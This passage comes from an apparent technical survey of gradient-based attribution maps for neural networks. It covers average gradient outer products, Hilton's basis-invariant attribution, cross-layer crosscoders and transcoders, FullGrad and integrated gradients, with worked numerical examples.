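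A network with one hidden layer shows why the two matrices might be related. Its gradient on each image is $W^\top d$, where $d$ lists the output weights of the hidden units that are on, with zeros for the rest. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives $G = W^\top D W$, where $D$ is the mean of $d d^\top$. The ansatz therefore means that, after training, $D$ has about the same effect as a multiple of the identity.

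$W^\top W$ and $G$ resemble each other partly because both contain the factor $W$. In the hand example, their cosine similarity is 0.92 (1 would mean exactly proportional), even though the network is untrained. High similarity in a trained network is evidence for the ansatz only if it is clearly higher than before training.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, writes that Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the relation for fully connected networks trained by gradient descent, and that later work extended it to convolutional networks. Other researchers treat the question as more open. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work whose title describes a "Features at Convergence Theorem" as a first-principles alternative to the ansatz. The ansatz also concerns the gradient of the network's output, so it gives no direct reason to expect the same relation for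 an arbitrary intermediate feature, though $G$ is just as easy to define there. Katakam also tested the diagonal of $G$ as a pixel map for image classifiers.

### Hilton's basis-invariant attribution

Stretched axes cause trouble because $G$ contains no information about how much each pixel's value normally varies. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton added this information in a 2024 note, *A basis-invariant version of attribution*. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) explain the method, which they describe as a "sensitivity-weighted analogue of PCA", and apply it to game-playing agents. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset.

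The method looks for a projection $P$, a matrix that keeps at most $k$ patterns and discards everything else. Formally, $P^2 = P$ and its rank is at most $k$. Among all such matrices, it seeks the one that minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left((I - P)\, S\, (I - P)^\top G\right).$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the images, which records how much each pair of pixels varies together. Replacing an image $x$ by its projected version removes $(I - P)(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean image. The product $(I - P) S (I - P)^\top$ is the covariance of these removed parts. Multiplying by $G$ weights this covariance by the feature's sensitivity, and the trace sums the diagonal entries of the result. Discarding a pattern adds little to this total if the images hardly vary along it or if the feature hardly responds to it.

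To first order, removing a part $e$ from an image changes the feature by $g \cdot e$. The objective equals the mean square of that change if the gradients are statistically independent of the removed parts, but they may not be. Suppose a pixel varies only in night photographs, while the feature depends on it only in daytime ones. The variation never changes the feature, but $S$ and $G$ both have a large entry for that pixel, so the method would treat it as important.

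The objective doesn't depend on the coordinates. Let $y = Ax$ for any invertible matrix $A$, which may turn, stretch or mix the axes. The covariance becomes $S' = A S A^\top$. Gradients change in the opposite way, so that $G' = A^{-\top} G A^{-1}$, and the same projection becomes $P' = A P A^{-1}$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{tr}\!\left((I-P')S'(I-P')^\top G'\right)
&= \operatorname{tr}\!\left(A(I-P)A^{-1} \cdot A S A^\top \cdot A^{-\top}(I-P)^\top A^\top \cdot A^{-\top} G A^{-1}\right) \\
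&= \operatorname{tr}\!\left(A\,(I-P)S(I-P)^\top G\, A^{-1}\right) \\
&= \operatorname{tr}\!\left((I-P)S(I-P)^\top G\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The inner pairs of $A$ and $A^{-1}$ cancel, and the last step moves $A^{-1}$ to the front, which doesn't change the trace. The best projection in one set of coordinates is therefore still the best after any invertible linear change of coordinates. A nonlinear change, such as gamma correction, which raises pixel values to a power, can still alter the result.

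When $G$ is the identity, the feature is equally sensitive to every pattern and the objective reduces to $\operatorname{tr}((I-P)S(I-P)^\top)$. This is the average squared difference between an image and its projected version, which PCA minimises. When $S$ is the identity, the method returns the leading eigenvectors of $G$. In general, the best patterns are the leading eigenvectors of the product $SG$.

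The two images in the hand example differ only in their third pixel, so Hilton's method returns $(0, 0, 1)$. $G$ alone gave $(5, 1, -7)$, a change that doesn't occur between these images. The pattern from $G$ is better for finding which edits to an image would move the feature, and Hilton's is better for finding which variation in the dataset does move it.

Because of this difference, a pixel can be bright in Hilton's map even if the feature doesn't depend on it. For a linear feature $w \cdot x$, the map is $Sw$, the covariance of each pixel with the feature. Suppose the feature depends only on the first of two pixels, which have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The map is then proportional to $(1, 0.9)$, so the second pixel is almost as bright as the first, even though changing it alone would not change the feature. The diagonal of $G$ is zero for the second pixel, so comparing it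 with the map shows that this brightness comes only from the correlation.

### Several outputs at once

Lintunen and Machado study a group of features by replacing $G$ with the mean of $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of all the features with respect to the pixels. This is the sum of the features' separate average gradient outer products, so effects of opposite sign on different features can't cancel. However, a feature with large gradients dominates the sum, and doubling a feature's scale quadruples its contribution.

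Computing $J$ exactly takes one backward pass per feature. The random signs used for convolutional positions also work here, because the outer products of the resulting gradients average to $J^\top J$.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, make a closely related calculation between neighbouring layers. They first rescale a layer's activations so that their covariance is the identity, then stack the Jacobians from every data point to find the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. In a small network trained on modular addition and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, these directions were more relevant to the computation than PCA directions and interacted more sparsely. In two small language models, including GPT2-small, they were no more interpretable than PCA directions, so removing the dependence on coordinates evidently doesn't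 guarantee directions that people can understand.

### Size, approximation and sign

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $G$ has about 22.7 billion entries and takes up roughly 91 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the covariance matrix is just as large. The diagonal of $G$ needs only about 600 kilobytes, as Katakam notes, which is one reason to settle for separate pixel scores.

Software can avoid building the full matrix. Since $Gu$ is the average of $g_k (g_k \cdot u)$, multiplying $G$ by a pattern requires only the stored gradients, which take up about 600 megabytes for 1,000 images. The same method works for $S$ with the centred images. Lintunen and Machado use the fast approximation in Hilton's note, which relies on randomised subspace iteration. In its basic form, this technique starts with a few random patterns, repeatedly multiplies them by the matrix, and keeps them from converging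 on the same pattern. Patterns with large eigenvalues grow fastest and soon dominate. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, separating their patterns takes many more rounds.

The sign of each map is arbitrary. If $u$ is an eigenvector, so is $-u$, so a program may draw the same pattern with red and blue swapped the next time it runs. Only the relative signs within a map matter, with opposite colours marking pixels that change in opposite directions. A feature and its negative also have the same $G$, so the map cannot show whether the pattern raises or lowers the feature. The sign of the average of $g_k \cdot u$ over the images can show which, provided the direction of the effect is consistent.

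Keeping several patterns adds another ambiguity, because Hilton's objective determines only the space they span. Any set of patterns that spans this space has the same score, so an individual map may be a mixture of patterns.

The matrix doesn't solve the problem of moving objects either. Suppose a detector's gradient has the same shape on every image but is equally likely to occur at any position, wrapping around at the edges. The entries of $G$ then depend only on the offset between two pixels, and such a matrix has waves of light and dark stripes as eigenvectors. A striped map may therefore reflect only changes in the object's position between images.

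### The same matrix inside a neutrino model

A layer inside a network often has few enough activations to compute the matrix in full. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, did this for a transformer that estimates a neutrino's direction of travel from simulated data for IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. The model condenses each event into 256 activations, which its final component, the direction head, turns into a direction in three dimensions. The researchers standardised these activations, took the derivatives with respect to them, and averaged $J^\top J$ over 8,000 events.

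Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that one axis, the leading eigenvector, accounted for 98% of the direction head's total sensitivity on held-out events. The axis was stable, differing by only 5.6 degrees from the one computed on those events. However, a minority of events with very large derivatives supplied nearly all of the total sensitivity, and on most events the head barely responded to small changes in any direction. The axis's share of each event's own sensitivity had a median of 0% and a mean of 14.9%, so the 98% figure does not show that every prediction depends on this axis.

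The hand example has a milder version of the same imbalance. The pattern $(5, 1, -7)$ accounts for 93% of the total, but its share is 99.8% on one image and 22% on the other. Squaring gives the image with the longer gradient most of the weight.

Moving the activations along the axis changed the predicted direction, so the axis did have a causal effect, but it didn't match any of the physical concepts that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had identified with a sparse autoencoder. Removing the autoencoder feature for bright, clean events increased the error of the predicted direction by only 0.034 degrees. For scale, replacing all the activations with their average moved the predicted direction itself by 56.4 degrees.

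They then trained an uncertainty head on the same activations to predict how large the direction error would be. Its leading axis held 78% of the total sensitivity, less than the direction head's, but it described a typical event better, with a median of 77% of each event's own sensitivity. Removing the feature for bright, clean events now had a clear effect: it multiplied one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. The same check takes little computation for pixel maps. Each image's gradient is projected onto the leading pattern, and the median share of the gradient's squared length along that pattern is reported beside the eigenvalue.

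## Combining maps across layers and components

Each map so far has been for a feature in a single layer, but many networks represent the same feature in several layers. Transformers and ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's activations forward so that each later block only adds to them. A fur detector that first appears in layer 5 may therefore still be present in layer 10, possibly along a different direction. Making one pixel map for this feature requires combining gradients from several layers, and the method of combining them can change which pixel is brightest.

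### Features with a direction in every layer

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads many layers instead of one. Each feature has a single shared activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} e_\ell \cdot h^{(\ell)}(x) + b\Big).$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ holds the activations of layer $\ell$, $e_\ell$ is the feature's encoder direction in that layer, and $b$ is a constant. The crosscoder approximates each layer's activations by summing $z\,d_\ell$ over all its features and adding a constant, where $d_\ell$ is a feature's decoder direction in that layer. A feature thus has one strength $z$ per input and its own direction in every layer. Two layers share a feature if it is active on the same data in both, even if its directions in the two layers differ.

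Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer language model. Most features had their longest decoder vector in one layer, and the vectors often shortened gradually in the layers before and after it. Their directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the vectors stayed long. A direction found in one layer therefore can't be relied on to represent the same feature a few layers later. The crosscoder also reached a lower loss than 18 separate sparse autoencoders with the same total number of features, which suggests that the layers hold a lot of redundant structure. However, it needed about twice the training compute to match their loss. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

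A cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the crosscoder, approximates the MLP blocks of a transformer, the small fully connected networks inside each layer. Each of its features reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with such transcoders. The largest one left the model's most likely next token unchanged on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents crosscoders as a way to analyse features that span layers and cross-layer transcoders as a way to trace circuits.

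In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied cross-layer transcoders to the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's vision transformer has one token per image patch and an extra class token that summarizes the whole picture. With 32-pixel patches, the original model classified 61.65% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Accuracy was 61.74% when the transcoder replaced the MLP outputs for the class token in all twelve layers, but fell to 51.12% when it replaced them for every token. Replacing them for every token in only the last five layers did not reduce accuracy (62.08%), so the loss comes from replacing the patch tokens' outputs in the early layers. This matters for pixel maps because every pixel's influence enters the network through those tokens.

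The transcoder reconstructs an MLP output $\hat y$ as a sum of parts $c_i$, one from each source layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues score each layer by

$$\frac{c_i \cdot \hat y}{\lVert \hat y \rVert^2},$$

averaged over tokens and images. The scores for one output add up to 1, and a layer that works against the total has a negative score. For instance, if two layers supply $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the output is $(3, 1)$ and the scores are 1.2 and −0.2. For patch tokens, each layer's output came mostly from that layer's own features. For the class token, credit was spread over many layers.

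To test the scores, Chatzoudis and colleagues removed each image's top-scoring source layer from the reconstruction of the final MLP output. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers left it at 80.56%. The other two datasets gave weaker results. On COCO, removing the top layer lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points. On CIFAR-100, keeping the top four layers (59.96%) was hardly better than removing the top one (59.68%), and both were below the full reconstruction's 61.31%. They did not test removing a random layer, so it is hard to tell how much of the ImageNet-100 drop depended on choosing the right one.

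These scores rank layers by contribution but don't show which pixels matter. A pixel map requires propagating each layer's direction back to the input through the Jacobian.

### Adding up the layers

Suppose a feature has direction $v_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, and let $J_\ell$ be the Jacobian of that layer's activations with respect to the pixels. A general recipe is to compute the mean absolute gradient for each layer and add the results with weights $w_\ell$:

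$$C_j = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \big( v_\ell^\top J_\ell(x^{(k)}) \big)_j \right|.$$

Each term needs one vector-Jacobian product per image. As with averaging over images, the result depends on whether you take absolute values before or after adding. For example, if a two-pixel image has gradients $(2, -1)$ for layer 1 and $(-2, 3)$ for layer 2, and both weights are 1, taking absolute values first gives $(4, 4)$, so the pixels are equally bright. Taking them after adding gives $(0, 2)$, which leaves the first pixel completely dark.

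For a crosscoder feature, $(0, 2)$ is the right sensitivity map if the two gradients come from the feature's encoder directions. The crosscoder sums its readings from all layers before applying the ReLU. Brightening the first pixel raises the reading from layer 1 and lowers the reading from layer 2 by the same amount, so the shared activation stays the same. A single backward pass from $z$ produces the signed sum of the gradients. The map $(4, 4)$ is useful for finding pixels that affect the individual readings, but it overstates their effect on the feature.

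A cross-layer transcoder feature is even simpler, because its encoder reads only one layer, so its activation has only one gradient. As with a sparse autoencoder, the map should use the encoder direction rather than the decoder directions, because other parts of the network can also write along the decoder directions. Summing maps over layers makes most sense when the layers have no shared activation, such as when a researcher has trained a separate linear classifier for "fur" on each layer.

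The weights raise a harder problem, because rescaling a layer can change the combined map without changing the function the network computes. Suppose we multiply all the incoming weights and constants of layer 2 by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10. A ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged, so layer 2's activations become ten times larger and the next layer undoes the change. But the gradient along a fixed direction $v_2$ is now $(-20, 30)$, and the combined map goes from $(4, 4)$ to $(22, 31)$, which makes the second pixel brighter than the first.

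*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) similarly points out that two networks can have the same derivatives of output with respect to input but different class activation maps, which are heatmaps computed from an internal layer.

One remedy is to divide each layer's map by its own total before adding:

$$\frac{(2, 1)}{3} + \frac{(2, 3)}{5} \approx (1.07,\ 0.93).$$

After the rescaling, layer 2 still contributes $(20, 30)/50$, so the combined map is unchanged. As a related precaution, Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer's activations before training crosscoders, so that every layer contributes comparably to the loss.

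Normalising every map to the same total gives a layer that hardly responds to the image as much influence as any other. For example, a third layer might have the very faint map $(0.01, 0.03)$. Without normalisation, adding it changes almost nothing, since the total becomes $(4.01, 4.03)$. With normalisation, it adds $(0.25, 0.75)$ and the result is about $(1.32, 1.68)$, which reverses the ranking of the pixels. A layer's map alone doesn't show whether it is faint because the layer uses small units or because the layer hardly matters. The calculation can distinguish these cases only if it includes how strongly later layers use the activations.

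### Splitting one gradient by component

The chain rule includes exactly this information. If every path from the pixels to the target crosses a given layer, the target depends on the image only through that layer's activations, so $f(x) = g(h(x))$ for some function $g$. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{i} \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_i}\, \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

Each term is the part of the pixel's effect that passes through component $i$. Multiplying $h_i$ by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the term unchanged, because the changes in its two factors cancel. Every term has the same units, a change in the target per change in a pixel, so the terms can be added without choosing a weight for each.

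In the three-pixel network from the first section, the feature was $h_1 + 2h_2$. Its gradient on the original image splits like this:

| Path | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $h_1$ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Through $h_2$ | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Signed sum | 4 | 1 | −6 |
| Sum after dropping signs | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The middle pixel scores 1 in the ordinary map and 3 if we remove the signs before combining the components. The difference measures how much the components oppose each other at that pixel. Both maps are worth keeping because a pixel with a small net effect may still have a large effect on each component.

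To compute one term, software can pause the backward pass at the chosen layer, set the gradient to zero for every component except one, and then continue to the pixels. It can also keep a group of components, such as all the positions of a channel in a convolutional layer or all the outputs of an attention head. Melander and colleagues multiply the same two kinds of derivative to show which parts of an image act through selected channels.

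The split shows which component carries an effect to a particular target. A component that responds strongly to a pixel receives no attribution if later layers don't use its output. This is appropriate for explaining the target, but a map explaining the component itself should use only the second factor.

### Counting the same effect more than once

Now suppose the network is a plain chain of $L$ layers, and someone adds up the split over all of them in the hope of a more complete map. Every layer's terms already add up to the whole gradient, so

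$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\, \frac{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}{\partial x_j} = L\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The total is the ordinary gradient map multiplied by $L$. If the signs are kept, every pixel is scaled by the same factor, which doesn't distort the map or add information.

Dropping the signs inside each layer makes it harder to see that the layers repeat the same gradient. In the three-pixel network, the hidden layer gives $(4, 3, 6)$, and the feature itself, which counts as a layer with one component, gives $(4, 1, 6)$. Their sum, $(8, 4, 12)$, gives the middle pixel more relative weight than the feature's map does, but only because less of the gradient cancels in the hidden layer before the signs are dropped.

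In a network with skip connections, the overlap is uneven. Each layer computes $h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + F_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)})$, where $F_\ell$ is the block's addition. If $F'_\ell$ is the block's own Jacobian, the Jacobian back to the pixels is

$$J_\ell = J_{\ell-1} + F'_\ell\, J_{\ell-1}.$$

With residual connections, each layer's Jacobian contains the previous layer's Jacobian plus what the block adds, so summing maps across layers counts earlier contributions more than once. Consider a feature that keeps the same direction through four layers. Pixel A raises it through the first block and pixel B through the fourth, each with a final gradient of 1. The layer maps are $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which add up to $(4, 1)$. Pixel A looks four times as important as pixel B only because it acts earlier. The last layer's map alone gives the correct attribution, $(1, 1)$.

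Splitting the gradient by block can still count a path more than once, since a path can pass through several blocks. If 12 blocks each add a copy of their input to the signal, the signal doubles 12 times and the gradient is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. This gradient is the sum of 4,096 paths that contribute 1 each. Half of them, 2,048, pass through any given block, so adding the contributions of all 12 blocks gives 24,576, six times the true gradient.

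A better split assigns each path to the last block it crosses. Expanding the layers one by one gives

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} F_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

so the gradient of $v \cdot h^{(L)}$ is the gradient of $v \cdot h^{(0)}$ plus the gradients of the additions $v \cdot F_\ell$. In the four-layer example, the additions have gradients $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with the correct sum. Assigning each path to the first block it crosses would be just as exact and would distribute the credit differently, so the choice needs stating.

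Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting in language models by cutting paths short. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and stop gradients at every MLP output. What remains is the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another, along skip connections and through attention. If the source feature $s$ has decoders $d_\ell$ and the target feature $t$ has encoder $e_t$, the weight between them is

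$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} d_\ell^\top\, J_{\ell \to t}\, e_t,$$

where $J_{\ell \to t}$ is the restricted Jacobian between layer $\ell$ and the target's layer, arranged so that the product is a single number. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the same construction, explains the sum over layers: one feature helps to reconstruct several MLP outputs, and each of these may influence the target.

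This is the closest published method to the weighted sum over layers, but it connects features to each other instead of to the pixels, keeps the signs, and has no free weights. Ameisen and colleagues also multiply $w_{s \to t}$ by the source feature's activation, which turns a sensitivity into a contribution. The contributions of all sources, including the input embeddings and the transcoder's errors, then add up to the target's value before its threshold. An indirect effect passes through a third feature, which has its own connections, so no path appears twice in one connection.

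Because the graph holds attention fixed, it leaves out any effect a feature has on the output by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why one word in an example prompt had almost no measured influence. In a vision transformer, holding attention fixed could similarly leave a pixel dark in the map even though that pixel determines which patches the model attends to.

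### FullGrad: a total that includes the biases

The additions in a residual network let us write the gradient as an exact sum. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) sought an exact sum for the output itself. Their method, FullGrad, collects terms from every layer and counts each term only once.

It starts from a property of ReLU networks without biases, the constants that layers usually add to their weighted sums. Multiplying the image $x$ by a positive number $k$ multiplies the output by the same number, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives $\nabla f(x) \cdot x = f(x)$. This is why the gradient times input scores in the three-pixel network, 2.0, 0.2 and −0.6, add up to the feature's value of 1.6.

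Biases break the equality. Srinivas and Fleuret restore it by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x + \nabla_b f(x) \cdot b.$$

For example, if the second hidden unit has a bias of −0.1, its activation falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the feature falls from 1.6 to 1.4. The pixel terms still add up to 1.6, and the bias term, $2 \times (-0.1) = -0.2$, accounts for the difference. A deeper network has more bias terms, but each bias still enters the sum only once, at its own layer.

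The decomposition accounts for the exact output without a reference image, but it gives some of the credit to the network's parameters instead of the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit. The decomposition assigns the whole output to the outer constant and nothing to the inner one. This may be of little use to someone who wants to know which pixels mattered.

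In a convolutional layer, the bias terms can form a picture. A channel uses the same bias at every position, and each position has its own derivative, so the products make a small map. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these maps with the pixel term:

$$S(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_{\ell} \sum_{c} \psi\big(f^b_{\ell, c}(x)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $f^b_{\ell, c}$ is the bias map of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. The displayed map is no longer complete, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge. It also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

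Rescaling each channel's map to run from 0 to 1 also removes the effect of the bias's size, because the bias is a single constant that multiplies the whole map. The exception is a bias of zero, which leaves the map blank. The bias terms made the total exact, but they affect the picture only through the derivatives that the biases multiply. The result is a sum of normalised absolute gradients over channels and layers, much like the weighted sum above, except that the backward passes stop at each layer's grid instead of continuing to the pixels. A channel with tiny derivatives counts as much as one with large derivatives, and layers with more channels contribute more maps to the sum. VGG-16, the image classifier in one of the paper's tests, has 4,224 convolutional channels, more than 70% of them in its last six convolutional layers.

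FullGrad's maps nevertheless did well in tests. On ImageNet, Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels each method ranked lowest, and VGG-16's output changed least with FullGrad's ranking. They removed the lowest-ranked pixels because blacking out the highest-ranked ones added so many artificial edges that several methods looked no better than random removal. On CIFAR-100, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, and accuracy fell most with FullGrad's ranking. The comparison included plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, a class activation map that weights each channel by its average gradient.

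These results support the whole procedure, including $\psi$, more than they support the completeness equation. Srinivas and Fleuret say that their choice of $\psi$ suits these two tests. Another experiment turned a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, which requires knowing which pixels count for and against each digit. A version that kept the signs and skipped the rescaling performed much better on this task. They advise choosing the post-processing to fit the application.

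### Multiplying the maps or keeping them apart

*There and Back Again* (2020) tested several ways of weighting layer maps on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. It scored them with the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the named object. A gradient method that the paper calls linear approximation benefited in particular from combining layers and gave the best results overall. This is evidence that different layers hold complementary information about where an object is. As with the 2013 localisation contest, though, it reveals little about why the network chose the class.

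One of the combinations was a weighted product, with weights based on classification accuracy. Unlike a sum, a product keeps the same relative pixel values when one layer's units change. In the two-layer example, the absolute maps $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$ have the product $(4, 3)$, which becomes $(40, 30)$ after layer 2 changes its units. But a zero in one layer makes a pixel dark in the product, however bright it is in the other layers. A product therefore suits a search for pixels that matter at every depth, but would hide a pixel that enters the computation late.

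Colour can keep some of the information that a sum or product discards. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) stacks maps from five depths and uses hue to show the average depth of activity at each location, from violet for early layers to red for late ones. White marks places active throughout the network. A place active only in the first and last layers gets a middle hue, as if the activity were halfway through the network.

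The option that needs the least processing is to show the layers' maps side by side. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, do this to find which parts of which training images led to a prediction on a test image. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they compute the gradient of the network's loss on each image with respect to the network's parameters, and use the cosine similarity between the two gradients as a score, $s$. The gradient of $s$ with respect to the training image then shows which of its pixels affect the score.

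For the layer-by-layer version, they compare the two images' gradients at a chosen layer of ResNet-18 and differentiate the similarity with respect to the training image's activations there. They drop the signs and average over the $C$ channels at each position $p$:

$$M^{(\ell)}_p = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{c,p}} \right|.$$

They make one map for each of the network's four stages, then enlarge each map to the size of the image. They don't add the maps together, so they need no weights and count nothing twice.

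Their example is a training photograph that includes a dog. The dog stands out in the maps from the first three stages and in the ordinary pixel map. In the fourth-stage map, the dog stands out less and the brightest area covers more of the picture. Summing the four maps would have mixed this spread into the sharper ones. Maps from later stages are blurrier partly because their resolution is lower. The third stage has a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. A cell can also respond to pixels well outside its own square, so the enlarged map shows only approximately which pixels are involved.

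The best stage seems to depend on the method, and one example can't establish which is best in general. *There and Back Again* found that Grad-CAM gives meaningful maps only at the last convolutional layer. At that same depth, Bacha and George's maps were no longer concentrated on the dog.

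## What can be proved about these maps

Every map so far starts from derivatives, so a proof about derivatives applies to all of them. Most of the proofs below are counterexamples, simple functions with misleading maps. They show that an inference from a map to a model can fail, but measuring how often it fails in trained networks takes experiments.

### Saturation

The one-pixel function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which also appeared in the discussion of FullGrad, rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its value is 1 and its gradient is 0, so the gradient map is dark, although only this pixel could have raised the output from 0 to 1. The same happens whenever a function levels off, or saturates, before the actual input.

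In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) describe a photograph that GoogleNet, an image classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. They mapped the absolute gradients of this probability, summed over the colours, and most of the bright pixels in the map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas of the photograph, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network evidently didn't need them to recognise the camera.

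The way people display maps helps to explain this result. The picture showed only relative brightness, so it did not reveal that the gradients on the full photograph were close to zero. A small change to the bright pixels would have affected the probability more than the same change elsewhere, but would still have hardly moved it. The map can therefore be correct about sensitivity and still be a poor guide to why the network recognised a camera.

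To check whether the camera result was typical, Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random ImageNet photographs and brightened each one gradually from black. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. Some flattening is unavoidable because probabilities can't exceed 1, but the class scores that the network converts into probabilities also flattened, as did the activations in intermediate layers. Saturation is therefore a risk for maps of internal features too. However, the evidence comes from one network, and dimming a whole photograph isn't the same as removing an object from it.

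### Integrated gradients and their axioms

The best-known remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

For the saturated function, with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. Software approximates the integral with a sum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

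The argument for integrated gradients is based on axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms in the table. The gradient fails some of them, and its absolute value fails those and one more.

| Axiom | Requirement | Signed gradient | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ | No | No |
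| Sensitivity (a) | If the image differs from the reference in one pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel's score isn't zero | No | No |
| Sensitivity (b) | A pixel that never affects the function scores zero | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their scores | Yes | No |
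| Symmetry | Two interchangeable pixels with equal values in the image, and equal values in the reference, get equal scores | Yes | Yes |

Despite its name, sensitivity (a) is a requirement on contributions, so we should expect a method that measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense to fail it. The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer integrated gradients only if you want to measure contributions.

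Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their axioms determine their method uniquely. They cite a theorem that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, and they prove that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found gaps in such uniqueness claims. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives counterexamples, including a path that doubles back and can assign a negative score to an input of a function that never decreases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restores uniqueness with different axioms.

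Another alternative is to average over several paths. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both have a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. A method that switches the inputs on one at a time, and averages over the two possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

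### The reference can bring the problem back

The choice of reference matters more than these disputes. In the three-pixel network, raising the third pixel to 0.4 halved the feature but left that pixel with a gradient of zero. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference doesn't fix this, because the second hidden unit stays off along the whole line from zero to the image and the third pixel still scores zero. The scores are $(1, -0.2, 0)$, which add up to the feature's value of 0.8, as completeness requires. If the reference is instead $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, which differs from the image only in the third pixel, that pixel scores −1.4, which equals the feature's change from 2.2 to 0.8.

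The same is true of any ReLU network without biases. The output scales with the image (the property that FullGrad starts from), so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the image, and integrated gradients with a zero reference equals gradient times input. The improvement on the saturated function therefore depended on that function's biases.

A zero reference can also represent different images, depending on how pixel values are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for the same handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradient maps are the same. Their integrated gradients maps differ when the reference is zero, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps match when both networks use a black image as the reference.

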